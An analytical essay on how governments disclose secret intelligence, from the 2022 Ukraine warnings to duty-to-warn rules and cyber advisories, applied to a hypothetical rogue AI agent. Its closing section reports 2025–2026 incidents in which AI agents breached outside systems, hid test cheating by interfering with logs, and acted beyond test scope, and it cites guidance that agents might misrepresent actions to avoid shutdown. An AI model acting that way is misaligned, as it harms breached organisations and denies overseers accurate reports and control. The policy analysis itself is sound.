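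A European foreign minister told Blinken during one heated conversation, "I'm old enough to remember 2003", and said he had believed the Americans then. John Foreman, Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, told Walker that the reluctance to trust London and Washington was "definitely a legacy of Iraq". Russian officials brought up Iraq too.

Blinken acknowledged the problem at the Security Council. He said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one", and that he would welcome Russia proving him wrong. This was a good answer. Powell had argued for an American invasion, so people died because he was wrong. If Blinken had been wrong, the main harm would have been embarrassment, and the world would have found out within weeks.

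Commercial satellite images helped persuade people more than any speech did. In 2003 few people outside governments could check Powell's photographs. By early 2022 companies such as Maxar were selling sharp images of Russian camps and equipment, and Russians were posting videos of tanks on trains. Journalists and amateur analysts could compare these with official claims. Dylan and Maguire ask why Russia would move field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition on such a scale for a bluff. The images also protected secret sources, because officials could point to pictures that anyone could buy.

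The images mostly supported claims that few governments disputed. No photograph could show what Putin intended or confirm that Russian intelligence was planning a fake video.

### What the disclosures achieved

The American and British claims turned out as follows.

| Claim | Evidence offered in public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An offensive early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops (3 December) | Satellite photographs and a map | Russia attacked on several fronts with a force of roughly that size |
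| A puppet government, perhaps under Murayev (22 January) | None | Russia failed to take Kyiv and installed nobody there |
| A staged atrocity video (3 February) | None | No such video appeared |
| An invasion "any day now" (11 February) | Estimates of Russia's forces | It began 13 days later |
| An invented pretext, then an attack that included Kyiv (17 February) | Little beyond the visible build-up | Russia accused Ukraine of genocide, then invaded and advanced on Kyiv |

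The claims about the attack itself were right, but outsiders still can't check the claims about specific plots. If no fake video appeared, Russia may have dropped the plan because of the disclosure, dropped it for other reasons, or never settled on it.

The disclosures failed in their most ambitious aim, which was to deter the invasion, but they don't deserve much of the blame. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and Putin expected a quick victory and thought Russia could bear the sanctions. Burns believed by November 2021 that Putin had made up his mind, and some CIA analysts later guessed that he had done so in the first half of 2020. If they are right, nothing the White House published in December could have changed much.

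Jones argues that the releases at least delayed the attack by creating distrust in Moscow and forcing Russia to rework its plans. Blinken also believed that publicly accusing Putin had gained time. However, officials told journalists that China had asked Russia to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, which would explain equally well why Russia did not attack on 16 February. Dylan and Maguire leave the question to historians with access to Russian sources.

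The case that the disclosures spoiled Russia's pretexts is stronger. In 2014, the unmarked soldiers in Crimea caused confusion abroad. In 2022, Russia blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the Donbas and accused it of preparing a radioactive incident, and Western governments quickly dismissed the accusations because they had expected something similar. But independent investigators exposed much of the Russian fakery without government help, and an invasion on that scale would have been hard to justify with any video. The disclosures probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

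The campaign was most effective at preparing allies. After about a month of briefings in the autumn, Washington and the allies who doubted the intelligence agreed to start planning in case it was right, even though they still disagreed about it. This planning helped several countries agree on sanctions just before the invasion.

Germany's response shows the limits of this success. In December its new government still described Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a private business project. By mid-February Chancellor Olaf Scholz was warning of serious consequences if Russia attacked, but he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline, and he kept Germany's ban on sending lethal weapons. He changed those policies only after Russia recognised two breakaway Ukrainian regions and then invaded.

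The United States and Britain mostly failed to convince France and Germany that the invasion was coming. General Eric Vidaud, who ran French military intelligence, lost his job over the misjudgement. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the war began and had to leave overland.

Showing the Europeans more intelligence might not have persuaded them. The foreign minister who remembered 2003 complained that the Americans had asked him to take their word for it, but Sullivan said they had held back nothing that would have made the difference. The account of Étienne de Poncins, the French ambassador in Kyiv, supports Sullivan. He said both sides had the same information about the troops on the border but differed over "what was in Putin's head". European analysts correctly calculated that Russia had too few soldiers to hold a hostile country, but wrongly concluded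 from this that Putin would not invade.

Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck Ukraine's economy, and he suspected that this was Putin's real plan. In November he secretly sent a senior official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake. In January Burns flew to Kyiv and warned him that Russian airborne troops would try to seize Hostomel airport, near the city. A week later Zelensky told Ukrainians to ignore predictions of war and promised that they would have barbecues that summer.

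Parts of Ukraine's military and intelligence services took the threat more seriously. The head of military intelligence had publicly predicted that Russia would attack in January or February, and some officials made limited preparations without telling the president. When Russian forces landed at Hostomel, American intelligence helped Ukrainian forces repel them. The most useful warnings to Ukraine were often private warnings to commanders about where to expect the enemy.

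The Americans and British were right about the danger of an invasion, but they also misjudged how to respond, because they made the large mistake of expecting Kyiv to fall within days. Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's defence minister, asked the Pentagon in November for more and better weapons, and the Pentagon firmly refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, whom people pity but don't buy expensive medicine for.

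### Where the scholars disagree

Scholars disagree about how new the campaign was. The foreword to Jones's monograph reports that many practitioners and academics saw a revolution in intelligence sharing. Dylan and Maguire call the campaign an evolution. They point out that the United States showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that since 2017 the United States and Britain had often published findings about who was behind cyberattacks. They accept that the pace was new, and so was the use of intelligence to spoil an operation before it happened.

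A second disagreement is about what disclosure can do to an adversary. Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman use the term "coercive disclosure" for publishing intelligence to pressure another state. They expect it to work poorly against a determined government that doesn't much mind exposure. Bettina Renz argues that the invasion was not a failure of Western deterrence, because the West had never had a strategy for deterring one and was only reacting to a crisis. Jones draws on both arguments and concludes that critics expected too much of disclosure.

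Some retired intelligence officers thought the governments had gone too far. Burton Gerber, who once ran the CIA's Soviet division, said just before the invasion that "our side has said too much". He worried that Putin could work out where the Americans had access and feed them false threats. William Burns, the CIA director at the time, defended the releases but said they should remain an exception, because careless handling is the surest way to lose good intelligence.

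Jones gives the fullest account so far of how the public releases fitted with private help to Ukraine, which went back to 2014. He is less convincing on the harm the releases did to Russian planning, because he relies on public Western sources. For these months, many of them are recollections by the officials who ran the campaign and had a motive to believe it had worked. He is more convincing when he predicts that disclosure on this scale will not become the "new normal", because the circumstances of 2022 were so favourable.

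### Whether a rogue AI sighting would meet the same conditions

Five circumstances made the Ukraine disclosures possible. A sighting of rogue AI would usually lack several of them.

The tanks on the Ukrainian border were clearly Russian, so officials could warn Putin and threaten him with sanctions. The analysts watching thirty servers in a foreign hosting firm don't know who built the agent that rents them. They can't threaten the agent with sanctions, and if they name the wrong government they could start a dispute with it. If they found that the agent came from a hostile state's laboratory, the case would be much more like 2022. Otherwise the main reason to publish would be to help possible victims protect themselves, who would need technical details more than a speech at the United Nations.

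The threat to Ukraine also had an approximate date, which forced officials to decide whether to publish. Intelligence about a surprise attack loses much of its value once the attack starts, so they gave up less by publishing it in February than they would have by publishing a secret that might stay useful for years. The agent at the hosting firm has no known schedule, unless the agency finds a plan in its notes or a timer in its code. If a warning led someone to shut the agent down before it did any harm, the public might think the warning had been a false alarm. Britain had this problem in 1961, when it sent troops to Kuwait to stop an Iraqi invasion that never came. Nobody could easily show whether the troops had prevented the attack or the intelligence had been wrong.

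Outside corroboration is the condition a rogue AI sighting is most likely to meet. It may also be the most important, because it makes a claim easier to believe and draws attention away from the secret source. Satellites can't photograph an AI agent, but the AI provider, a victim or a security company might have records of it, as a monitoring team did in the Hugging Face case.

But those outsiders would mostly confirm that something was happening, and governments would probably still argue about whether a person was behind it. The French and American governments could agree on the number of Russian troops and still disagree about Putin's intentions. Similarly, they could agree that the thirty servers were copying files to one another but disagree about whether a criminal gang was responsible. The invasion settled the argument about Putin within weeks, but governments might never find out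 whether anyone was directing the agent.

In 2022 the president wanted the intelligence disclosed because it served a policy he had already chosen. Without him, the agencies might well have kept most of it secret, as they had in 2014. Publicising a rogue agent from an American laboratory would not serve a policy of keeping America ahead in AI. The president would also have to hear about the agent, and a report of a strange customer at a hosting firm is less likely to reach him than a report of more than 100,000 soldiers on a border.

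Finally, American intelligence on Russia largely survived the disclosures. In October 2022 the United States still intercepted the Russian commander in Ukraine discussing the possible use of a nuclear weapon. Outsiders can't know whether particular sources were lost. But the Americans and British had many kinds of evidence, and people who saw it told Walker that much of the key material came from satellites and intercepts. Russia could not hide an army from satellites even when it knew it was being watched. By contrast, the agency in the hosting firm has only one way to see the agent. If a warning led the firm to find the intrusion, the agency could lose sight of both the agent and the state hackers it was there to watch.

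## Warnings, advisories and releases ordered by law

A president backed the disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine. Officials also disclose secret evidence through more routine channels, some of which they must use whether or not a president takes an interest. Many of these channels reach far fewer people than a public release would.

| Route | Who starts it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
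| Tearline | The agency that wrote the report, or another agency that asks | Officials with lower clearance or none, and sometimes companies |
| Duty to warn | An American agency that learns of a threat to life | The intended victim, or whoever protects the victim |
| Joint cyber advisory | Cyber agencies, usually from several countries | Anyone |
| Release ordered by law | Congress | Congress and the public |
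| Notification of the intelligence committees | The heads of the agencies | Committee members and cleared staff |
| Protected whistleblowing | An employee | An inspector general, then perhaps the committees |
| US–China AI incident channel | Either government | The other government |

### Tearlines

The note that American officials hurriedly wrote for Ukraine's foreign minister was in effect a tearline, a shareable version of a secret report. The name comes from paper reports that had a shareable version below a line across the page, which the reader could tear off and pass on. The current rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

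Agencies must include a tearline in any report that contains threat information and carries the originator-control marking, except in certain products such as the president's daily brief. If a report has no tearline, or one that says too little, another intelligence agency can ask for a better one. The agency that wrote the report normally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or the country's critical infrastructure. It must justify a refusal, which the requesting agency can appeal.

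These deadlines only help someone who knows the report exists. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would most want a tearline about the thirty servers, is not legally an intelligence agency, so it would have to ask through the intelligence office of its parent department, Homeland Security.

The hosting-firm report may not count as threat information, because the directive doesn't define the term and many of its examples concern terrorism. An AI agent that has only rented servers has not threatened anyone, though a report that it had started probing an American power company would probably qualify.

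The accuracy rules for tearlines suit AI sightings fairly well. A tearline has to be consistent with the original report, so its writer could not call an AI agent rogue if the analysts thought a criminal gang was just as likely to be responsible. When an unevaluated report of a domestic threat names an American target or location, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline with it, marking the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". So agencies already circulate some warnings they have not been able to check.

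But writers may leave out details that identify the source, information that foreign governments shared with restrictions on its use, and sensitive compartmented information, a tightly controlled category that includes much signals intelligence. Nearly everything the analysts know about the thirty servers could fall under one of these exceptions. Writers might state in a tearline only that a customer of a foreign hosting company appears to be copying AI software between servers, which would not help anyone find the agent.

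### The duty to warn

American agencies have a stronger obligation when someone's life is in danger. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper signed Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, in July 2015. It requires an agency to warn the intended victim, or the people responsible for protecting the victim, if the agency has "credible and specific" information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The duty covers victims of any nationality, and threats against buildings or institutions as well as named people.

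One senior officer checks that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and another decides whether to waive the duty. An agency can waive it if the victim already knows, if it has no reasonable way to deliver the warning, or if the victim appears to be a terrorist, a drug trafficker or someone involved in violent crime. It can also waive the duty if the warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. If no waiver applies, officials who are unsure whether the threshold is met should give the warning. They prepare an unclassified tearline where possible, and can deliver the warning anonymously if nothing else would protect the source.

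The best-known use of the duty to warn came in March 2024. American intelligence had learned that Islamic State was planning an attack in Moscow. On 7 March the American embassy there publicly told its citizens to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours, and the United States also warned the Russian authorities privately. President Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail on 19 March. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of the city. The White House said afterwards that it had shared the information with Russia under the duty to warn. The *Washington Post* later reported that the Americans had named the hall as a possible target, while the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said the information had been too general.

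So the United States will warn even a hostile government while arming that government's opponent in a war. But this warning put the intelligence source at less risk than it might seem, because the source was presumably inside or close to Islamic State and Russia was not the target of the collection. In the hosting-firm case, a warning would go to the people whose network the agency had entered. The embassy's public alert also followed a separate State Department policy, which generally requires officials who warn their own staff of a threat to warn other Americans in the country too.

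An agent that only steals money or computing power would almost certainly fall below the threshold, even if it emptied the accounts of ten thousand people, because the definition of a serious injury requires a substantial risk of death, or permanent disfigurement or impairment. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raised this problem on a national security blog a month after Clapper signed the directive.

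The case is harder if the agent's notes show that it is about to shut down a particular hospital's computers to use their processors. The agent may not plan to hurt anyone, and the directive defines an intentional killing as a deliberate one. A lawyer could still argue that "intentional" applies only to killing, so that a threat of serious injury counts even if the injury is a side effect. Since officials should resolve doubts in favour of the victim, the agency would probably warn the hospital. If telling the hospital to disconnect the machines that night was enough, the agency would have no duty to mention AI or to warn anyone else.

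Another directive, ODNI's *ICD 190*, sets a lower bar for computer attacks, but it only governs alerts inside the government. It lists the critical information that agencies must rush to the president and other senior officials, including cyberattacks that affect essential services and malicious cyber activity with significant consequences. A rogue agent that cut off a city's water would qualify, but one that merely ran on thirty rented servers would not. Officials would have little guidance for cases in between. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

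Outsiders cannot easily check whether agencies obey the duty to warn. The directive gives victims no right to sue. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute sued for records showing whether American agencies had known of a threat to him. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that the agencies could refuse to confirm or deny having such records. The institute did obtain several agencies' internal procedures, which it lists in *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, but the CIA had redacted much of its own. Warnings to Americans inside the United States are better documented. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, a summary of the federal statute, an agency head who gives one must tell the FBI's director, who must keep a record of it.

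### Volt Typhoon and the joint advisory

Cyber agencies can also publish what they know as a technical advisory. No law requires them to, and they decide when a threat warrants one. In practice they publish when many organisations may be at risk and can do something about it, so advisories are the most promising way for evidence of rogue AI to become public.

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the American government attributes to the Chinese state. On 24 May 2023 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published an advisory about the group, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (NSA, 2023). The advisory's marking lets anyone redistribute it. The title refers to the group's use of tools already built into Windows instead of its own malicious software. This lets the hackers blend in with ordinary system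 activity and leave fewer traces in the default logs (CISA, 2023).

Spotting an AI agent that uses the same programs as a systems engineer is a very similar problem, and the agencies' response could work there too. They published the commands that the hackers had typed on victims' machines, and warned that administrators sometimes type the same ones. They told companies to store logs where an intruder could not alter them and to look for unusual activity in administrators' accounts. A defender could use all of this without knowing how the agencies had first noticed the group.

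The advisory credited private companies with finding that the activity affected American infrastructure. Microsoft published its own account the same day, and *U.S. and International Partners Release Advisory on PRC State-Sponsored Malicious Cyber Activity* (Masse, 2023), a CISA notice, linked to it. The *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies and Microsoft had detected the intrusions around February, about three months earlier. Readers could see a commercial explanation for most of the published details, whatever secret collection the NSA had, much as Reginald Hall had arranged another explanation for how the Zimmermann telegram was obtained.

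The agencies went further on 7 February 2024. TSA (2024), the American transport security agency, announced that the government had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The second advisory, CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, came with a downloadable list of technical signs to search for, and CISA (2024) released a companion guide to detecting the use of built-in tools. The advice applied "regardless of threat actor", according to NASCUS's *CISA and Partners Release Advisory on PRC-sponsored Activity & Supplemental Guidance* (2024), a notice for credit-union regulators. NASCUS also attributed the practical information in the advisory to American incident response work on victims' networks.

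The agencies concluded that China was preparing to launch destructive attacks in a crisis. Outsiders could check this conclusion much less easily. The agencies pointed out that many of the targets had little value for spying, which makes the conclusion sensible, but it is still an inference about motive. China denied responsibility, and in 2024 its national virus response centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang. Most Western security companies accept the American attribution, but governments could have a similar dispute over an AI agent.

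An advisory about a rogue agent could avoid that dispute by not saying who was behind it. The agencies could publish the names of the files the agent copies and describe how it rents replacement servers and what its traffic looks like, so that readers could search for these signs. A hosting company could act on that advice whether or not anyone was directing the agent.

The Volt Typhoon advisories could quote logs from victims, which the agency inside the hosting firm would still lack. While the agent is only using thirty rented servers, every useful sign comes from the agency's secret access. Issuing an advisory becomes much easier once the agent breaks into a company that calls for help, but by then the agent may have done some damage.

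Allies can help publish American evidence only if the United States has shared it with them. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered agencies not to share information about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations with Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand unless it was already public, according to CBS News' *Gabbard barred sharing intelligence on Russia-Ukraine negotiations with "Five Eyes" partners*. A similar order about AI would leave these allies with only their own evidence.

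### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The same group of allied agencies, apart from the FBI, has already published advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The NSA and the British cyber centre, part of GCHQ, co-wrote it, and these agencies might see a rogue agent before anyone else.

The guidance gives general advice and does not report any sighting of rogue AI. The agencies sort the dangers of AI agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, connections to other systems, and the difficulty of working out who is accountable for an agent's actions. They illustrate each with an invented scenario. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances and email. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments in the agent's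 name. The company's logs look normal because the agent had permission to approve payments.

A short passage headed "Rogue agents" mostly concerns agents that an attacker has compromised, for example by stealing credentials or tampering with software. Such an agent may be outside its owner's control, but a person is directing it. The passage on deceptive behaviour comes closer to rogue AI. The agencies write there that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. They do not name a system or an incident.

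Most of the recommendations are for organisations that run their own agents. An organisation should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and should never give them unrestricted access. It should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of those identities, and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. It should also require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. These measures might stop a company's own agent from going rogue, but they would do less against someone else's agent that logs in with a password stolen from a person.

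The agencies also admitted that threat intelligence about AI agents was "still evolving", and that industry reports focused on the misuse of AI platforms rather than on dangers specific to agents. They may have had no sightings, or had some they were unwilling to share. The text doesn't indicate which. The guidance predates the July intrusion into Hugging Face. A follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on 24 July, about a week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, again recommended several layers of security and human oversight.

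The May guidance shows that these agencies can agree on a public text about AI agents, which is useful groundwork. But it is poor evidence of how they would handle a real case, because they can publish general advice without losing any access.

### Releases that Congress orders

Congress can pass a law requiring agencies to declassify information they would rather keep secret. Such a law needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. Congress does not have to meet any threshold of harm or certainty, so it could order the release of evidence of rogue AI if enough members wanted it published.

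In March 2023 Congress unanimously passed the COVID-19 Origin Act. The act gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" about possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied coronaviruses, and the start of the pandemic. The release had to include the names, symptoms and jobs of researchers there who had fallen ill in the autumn of 2019. The director could redact only what was necessary to protect sources and methods. President Biden signed the act, but said he would apply it consistently with his constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure would harm national security.

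ODNI released its report on 23 June, five days late. The report had only a few pages of substance, and ODNI had written a new summary instead of releasing redacted versions of the underlying documents. It did not name the sick researchers, but it said that several had been mildly ill, that some of their symptoms were consistent with COVID-19 but did not establish it, and that there was no sign that any had been hospitalized with such symptoms. The agencies had judged that this information neither supported nor refuted the lab-leak theory. The report also disclosed that the laboratory had worked with China's army on some research, and how the various agencies leaned on the question of the virus's origin. Josh Hawley and Mike Braun, the senators who had written the law, complained that ODNI had not complied with it.

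They had reason to complain, since the law required information and ODNI mostly supplied conclusions. The conclusions were still useful. The press had reported for two years that sick researchers might be the decisive clue, and the report gave good grounds for thinking they were not. A law about rogue AI might produce something similar, such as a paragraph confirming that an agent had copied itself to servers abroad and that the agencies disagreed about whether anyone controlled it. That paragraph would settle whether the copying had happened, though nobody could use it to search a network.

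The reports on unidentified anomalous phenomena (commonly called UFOs) are a closer precedent, because they deal with sightings that the government cannot explain. In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed a Pentagon programme that had studied such sightings, and Navy pilots began to describe theirs in public. The Senate Intelligence Committee then asked for an unclassified assessment, which ODNI published in June 2021. The nine-page assessment covered 144 reports from government sources since 2004. Analysts could explain only one with high confidence, as a large, deflating balloon. More than one sensor had recorded the object in 80 cases.

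Congress later made the reports annual. The November 2024 edition covered 757 new cases, mostly from the preceding year. The Pentagon office that investigates them had set aside 444 for lack of data and thought 21 deserved closer study.

The public versions of these reports kept mainly the totals, the broad explanations and a few short case descriptions. They left out most of the dates, places and sensor readings, and the reports had classified versions or annexes. In 2022 the Navy refused to release more of its videos because they might reveal information about its operations and capabilities to adversaries. It had earlier released three that the press had already obtained. Such a video is often secret because it shows how well the camera works, whatever the object turns out to be. Similarly, the agency at the hosting firm could be willing to admit that a strange program exists but unwilling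 to show how clearly it can see the firm's billing records.

Two features of the annual reports would also suit AI. Agencies can count a sighting without explaining it, and Congress can receive a report of a sighting it didn't already know about. The COVID-19 law worked only because everyone already knew about the pandemic. A standing requirement to report every AI agent that agencies observe and cannot attribute would catch cases unknown outside the agencies. No such requirement appears to exist.

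An annual report would be far too slow to help anyone defend a network. Bare totals also leave room for speculation, as the reports on aerial sightings have shown, and they depend on where people look. The 2021 assessment noted that sightings clustered around military training areas, where there are more sensors and more pilots who have been told to report. A rise in the number of unexplained AI agents reported might only mean that the NSA had hired more people to search for them.

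### Telling the intelligence committees

Some members of Congress might learn of a sighting of rogue AI in secret, long before any public report. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including significant failures. Agency heads report on their own initiative, and the committees can also request information.

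The law covers what agencies do more clearly than what they find. The secret access to the hosting firm is an intelligence activity, but the discovery of a strange customer there is a result of that activity, and an agency could reasonably decide not to notify the committees of one ambiguous result. If the AI agent later damaged American companies and it emerged that the agency had watched it for a month, that would look like a significant failure, which the agency would have to report. The law also lets agencies consider the need to protect exceptionally sensitive matters when they decide how to inform the committees.

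Intelligence reporting to Congress has sometimes been interrupted. In *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) of Reuters reported that lawmakers and their staff twice briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office, first in the days after American forces attacked Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press. NDTV's fuller text of the story, *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, adds that her office stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025 and that her successor, Jay Clayton, resumed those briefings.

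Banco and Landay relied on unnamed sources, two of them for the interruptions after Iran and Venezuela, and the interruptions were short. But they came during crises, when the committees had most reason to want the reports, and a frightening AI incident would be another such crisis.

According to the same reporting, the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks, and the CIA stopped co-writing the joint assessments of the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that combines the agencies' views. The CIA says it still participates fully. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation. If the agent came from an American laboratory that the White House wanted to support, analysts might not write down an unwelcome judgement, and the committees couldn't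 then be told about it.

Members of Congress who hear of a sighting mostly have to keep it secret. Each intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full House or Senate decides. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo accusing the FBI of abusing its surveillance powers, over the FBI's public objections. President Trump had agreed to the release, so it is weak evidence of whether Congress would overrule a president. Individual senators also have constitutional immunity for what they say in the Senate, and in 1971 Mike Gravel used it to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. Few members have followed him, because they could lose their access to secrets and their colleagues' trust.

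Britain's equivalent, the Intelligence and Security Committee, depends more on the government. The prime minister can remove sensitive material from its reports before publication and largely controls when they appear. Its report on Russian interference reached Boris Johnson in October 2019, and Parliament published it in July 2020.

### Whistleblowers

If an agency's leaders kept a sighting from the intelligence committees, an employee could still try to get it to the committees. Under a 1998 law, an American intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the concern is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the committees.

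An urgent concern means a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress. Policy disagreements do not count. A sighting of rogue AI would therefore not qualify by itself, and neither would an analyst's belief that the public ought to know. A complaint that officials had classified the sighting to spare a laboratory embarrassment would qualify, because the executive order forbids classifying information for that reason, but the analyst would need evidence of the motive.

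This route can also fail. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the advice of Justice Department lawyers, did not forward it within the required seven days. Congress still received the text in late September because the inspector general had told the committees that the complaint existed, and the press had taken up the story.

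The law protects employees who use these channels but not those who go to a newspaper. British rules are similar. A GCHQ employee can take a concern to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner but has no public-interest defence under the Official Secrets Act for publishing it.

Whistleblowing can produce claims without proof. David Grusch, a former American intelligence officer, complained to an inspector general about secret work on unidentified craft and then testified to a House subcommittee in July 2023. He said under oath that the government had recovered craft of non-human origin, but that he could give the details only in private. The Pentagon's investigators reported the next year that they had found no evidence of this. A whistleblower who said that the NSA was watching a runaway AI might be right, but the public could find the claim just as hard to verify.

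Employees of AI companies are better placed to disclose evidence because most of what they know is not classified. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and legal safeguards for them. In the hosting-firm case, an engineer at the AI provider who noticed the odd account could tell CISA, or in principle the public, without revealing classified information.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

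Governments can also warn each other. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on what it called super intelligence. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. Either government could presumably start an exchange, but no threshold for doing so appears to be public.

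A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests a possible threshold. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. It did not have to know the cause first. Applied to AI, the same wording would cover an agent that neither side had ordered into the other's networks, and a government could report it before its analysts had decided who was behind it.

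The channel would be most useful for preventing officials from mistaking a rogue agent for a deliberate attack. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might well blame the US government, especially after reading about the US Army's search for agents that copy themselves. A quick message that the laboratory had lost control of the agent, with advice on how to stop it, could help far more than any public statement.

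Chinese officials would have to answer the call and believe the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. If the thirty servers were in China, Beijing would also learn from the message that American intelligence had penetrated the firm. The United States could more easily report an AI agent it found on its own networks, or one that an American laboratory admitted to losing.

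## Who disclosed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, and what official silence shows

Companies, researchers and reporters revealed most of the AI incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026. Few came out through the official routes for releasing intelligence. In two of the main cases, human attackers were using AI as a tool, so these were not cases of rogue AI.

| Incident | Who noticed | Who made it public | Time from event to publication | Rogue AI? |
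|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Anthropic's Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic, November 2025 | About two months | No, human attackers |
| Intrusions into three companies by Anthropic's test agents, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in a later review | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to four months | Yes |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | 97 days | Yes |
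| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July, then OpenAI | Three days after the attack ended | Yes |
| Unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026 | The institute, and separately a student | The institute, early August | Weeks | Yes |
| Probing of US government websites, summer 2026 | Transluce, a research lab | Transluce and OpenAI, 25 September | Unclear | Yes |
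| Breach of unclassified systems at the CIA and other agencies, found by November 2026 | The agencies | The press, through unnamed officials, 25 November | Unknown | No, human attackers |

### How the cases came out

Anthropic itself disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with people choosing the targets and the model doing most of the work. Anthropic also said it was already coordinating with the authorities during its investigation in September. Some officials therefore knew weeks before the public did, and they apparently left the announcement to the company.

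Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI concluded that the intruders were probably its own agents. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, later told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 helped to compromise Hugging Face, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. They had also spent days hiding that they were cheating on the tests, partly by interfering with logs. Common Dreams' opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* points out that the public learned so much only because outside researchers could examine the case.

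The breach led other companies to check their own tests. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Anthropic found that its models had got into three outside companies since April through an internet connection that a vendor had left open. Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report that reflected poorly on itself. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 test runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and had no monitoring designed for the tests, so it noticed the problem only through its general network monitoring. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of that summer's incidents that "the common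 failure was that they weren't being monitored." If developers don't monitor their agents, outsiders are more likely to notice incidents first.

Transluce disclosed the probing of American government websites, reporting that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI confirmed this and said its agents had also meddled with the sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that none of the incidents were breaches. Three House Democrats nevertheless described the same events as unauthorised access in a letter to AI companies, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. The affected agencies could have resolved this disagreement, but none appears to have published its own account.

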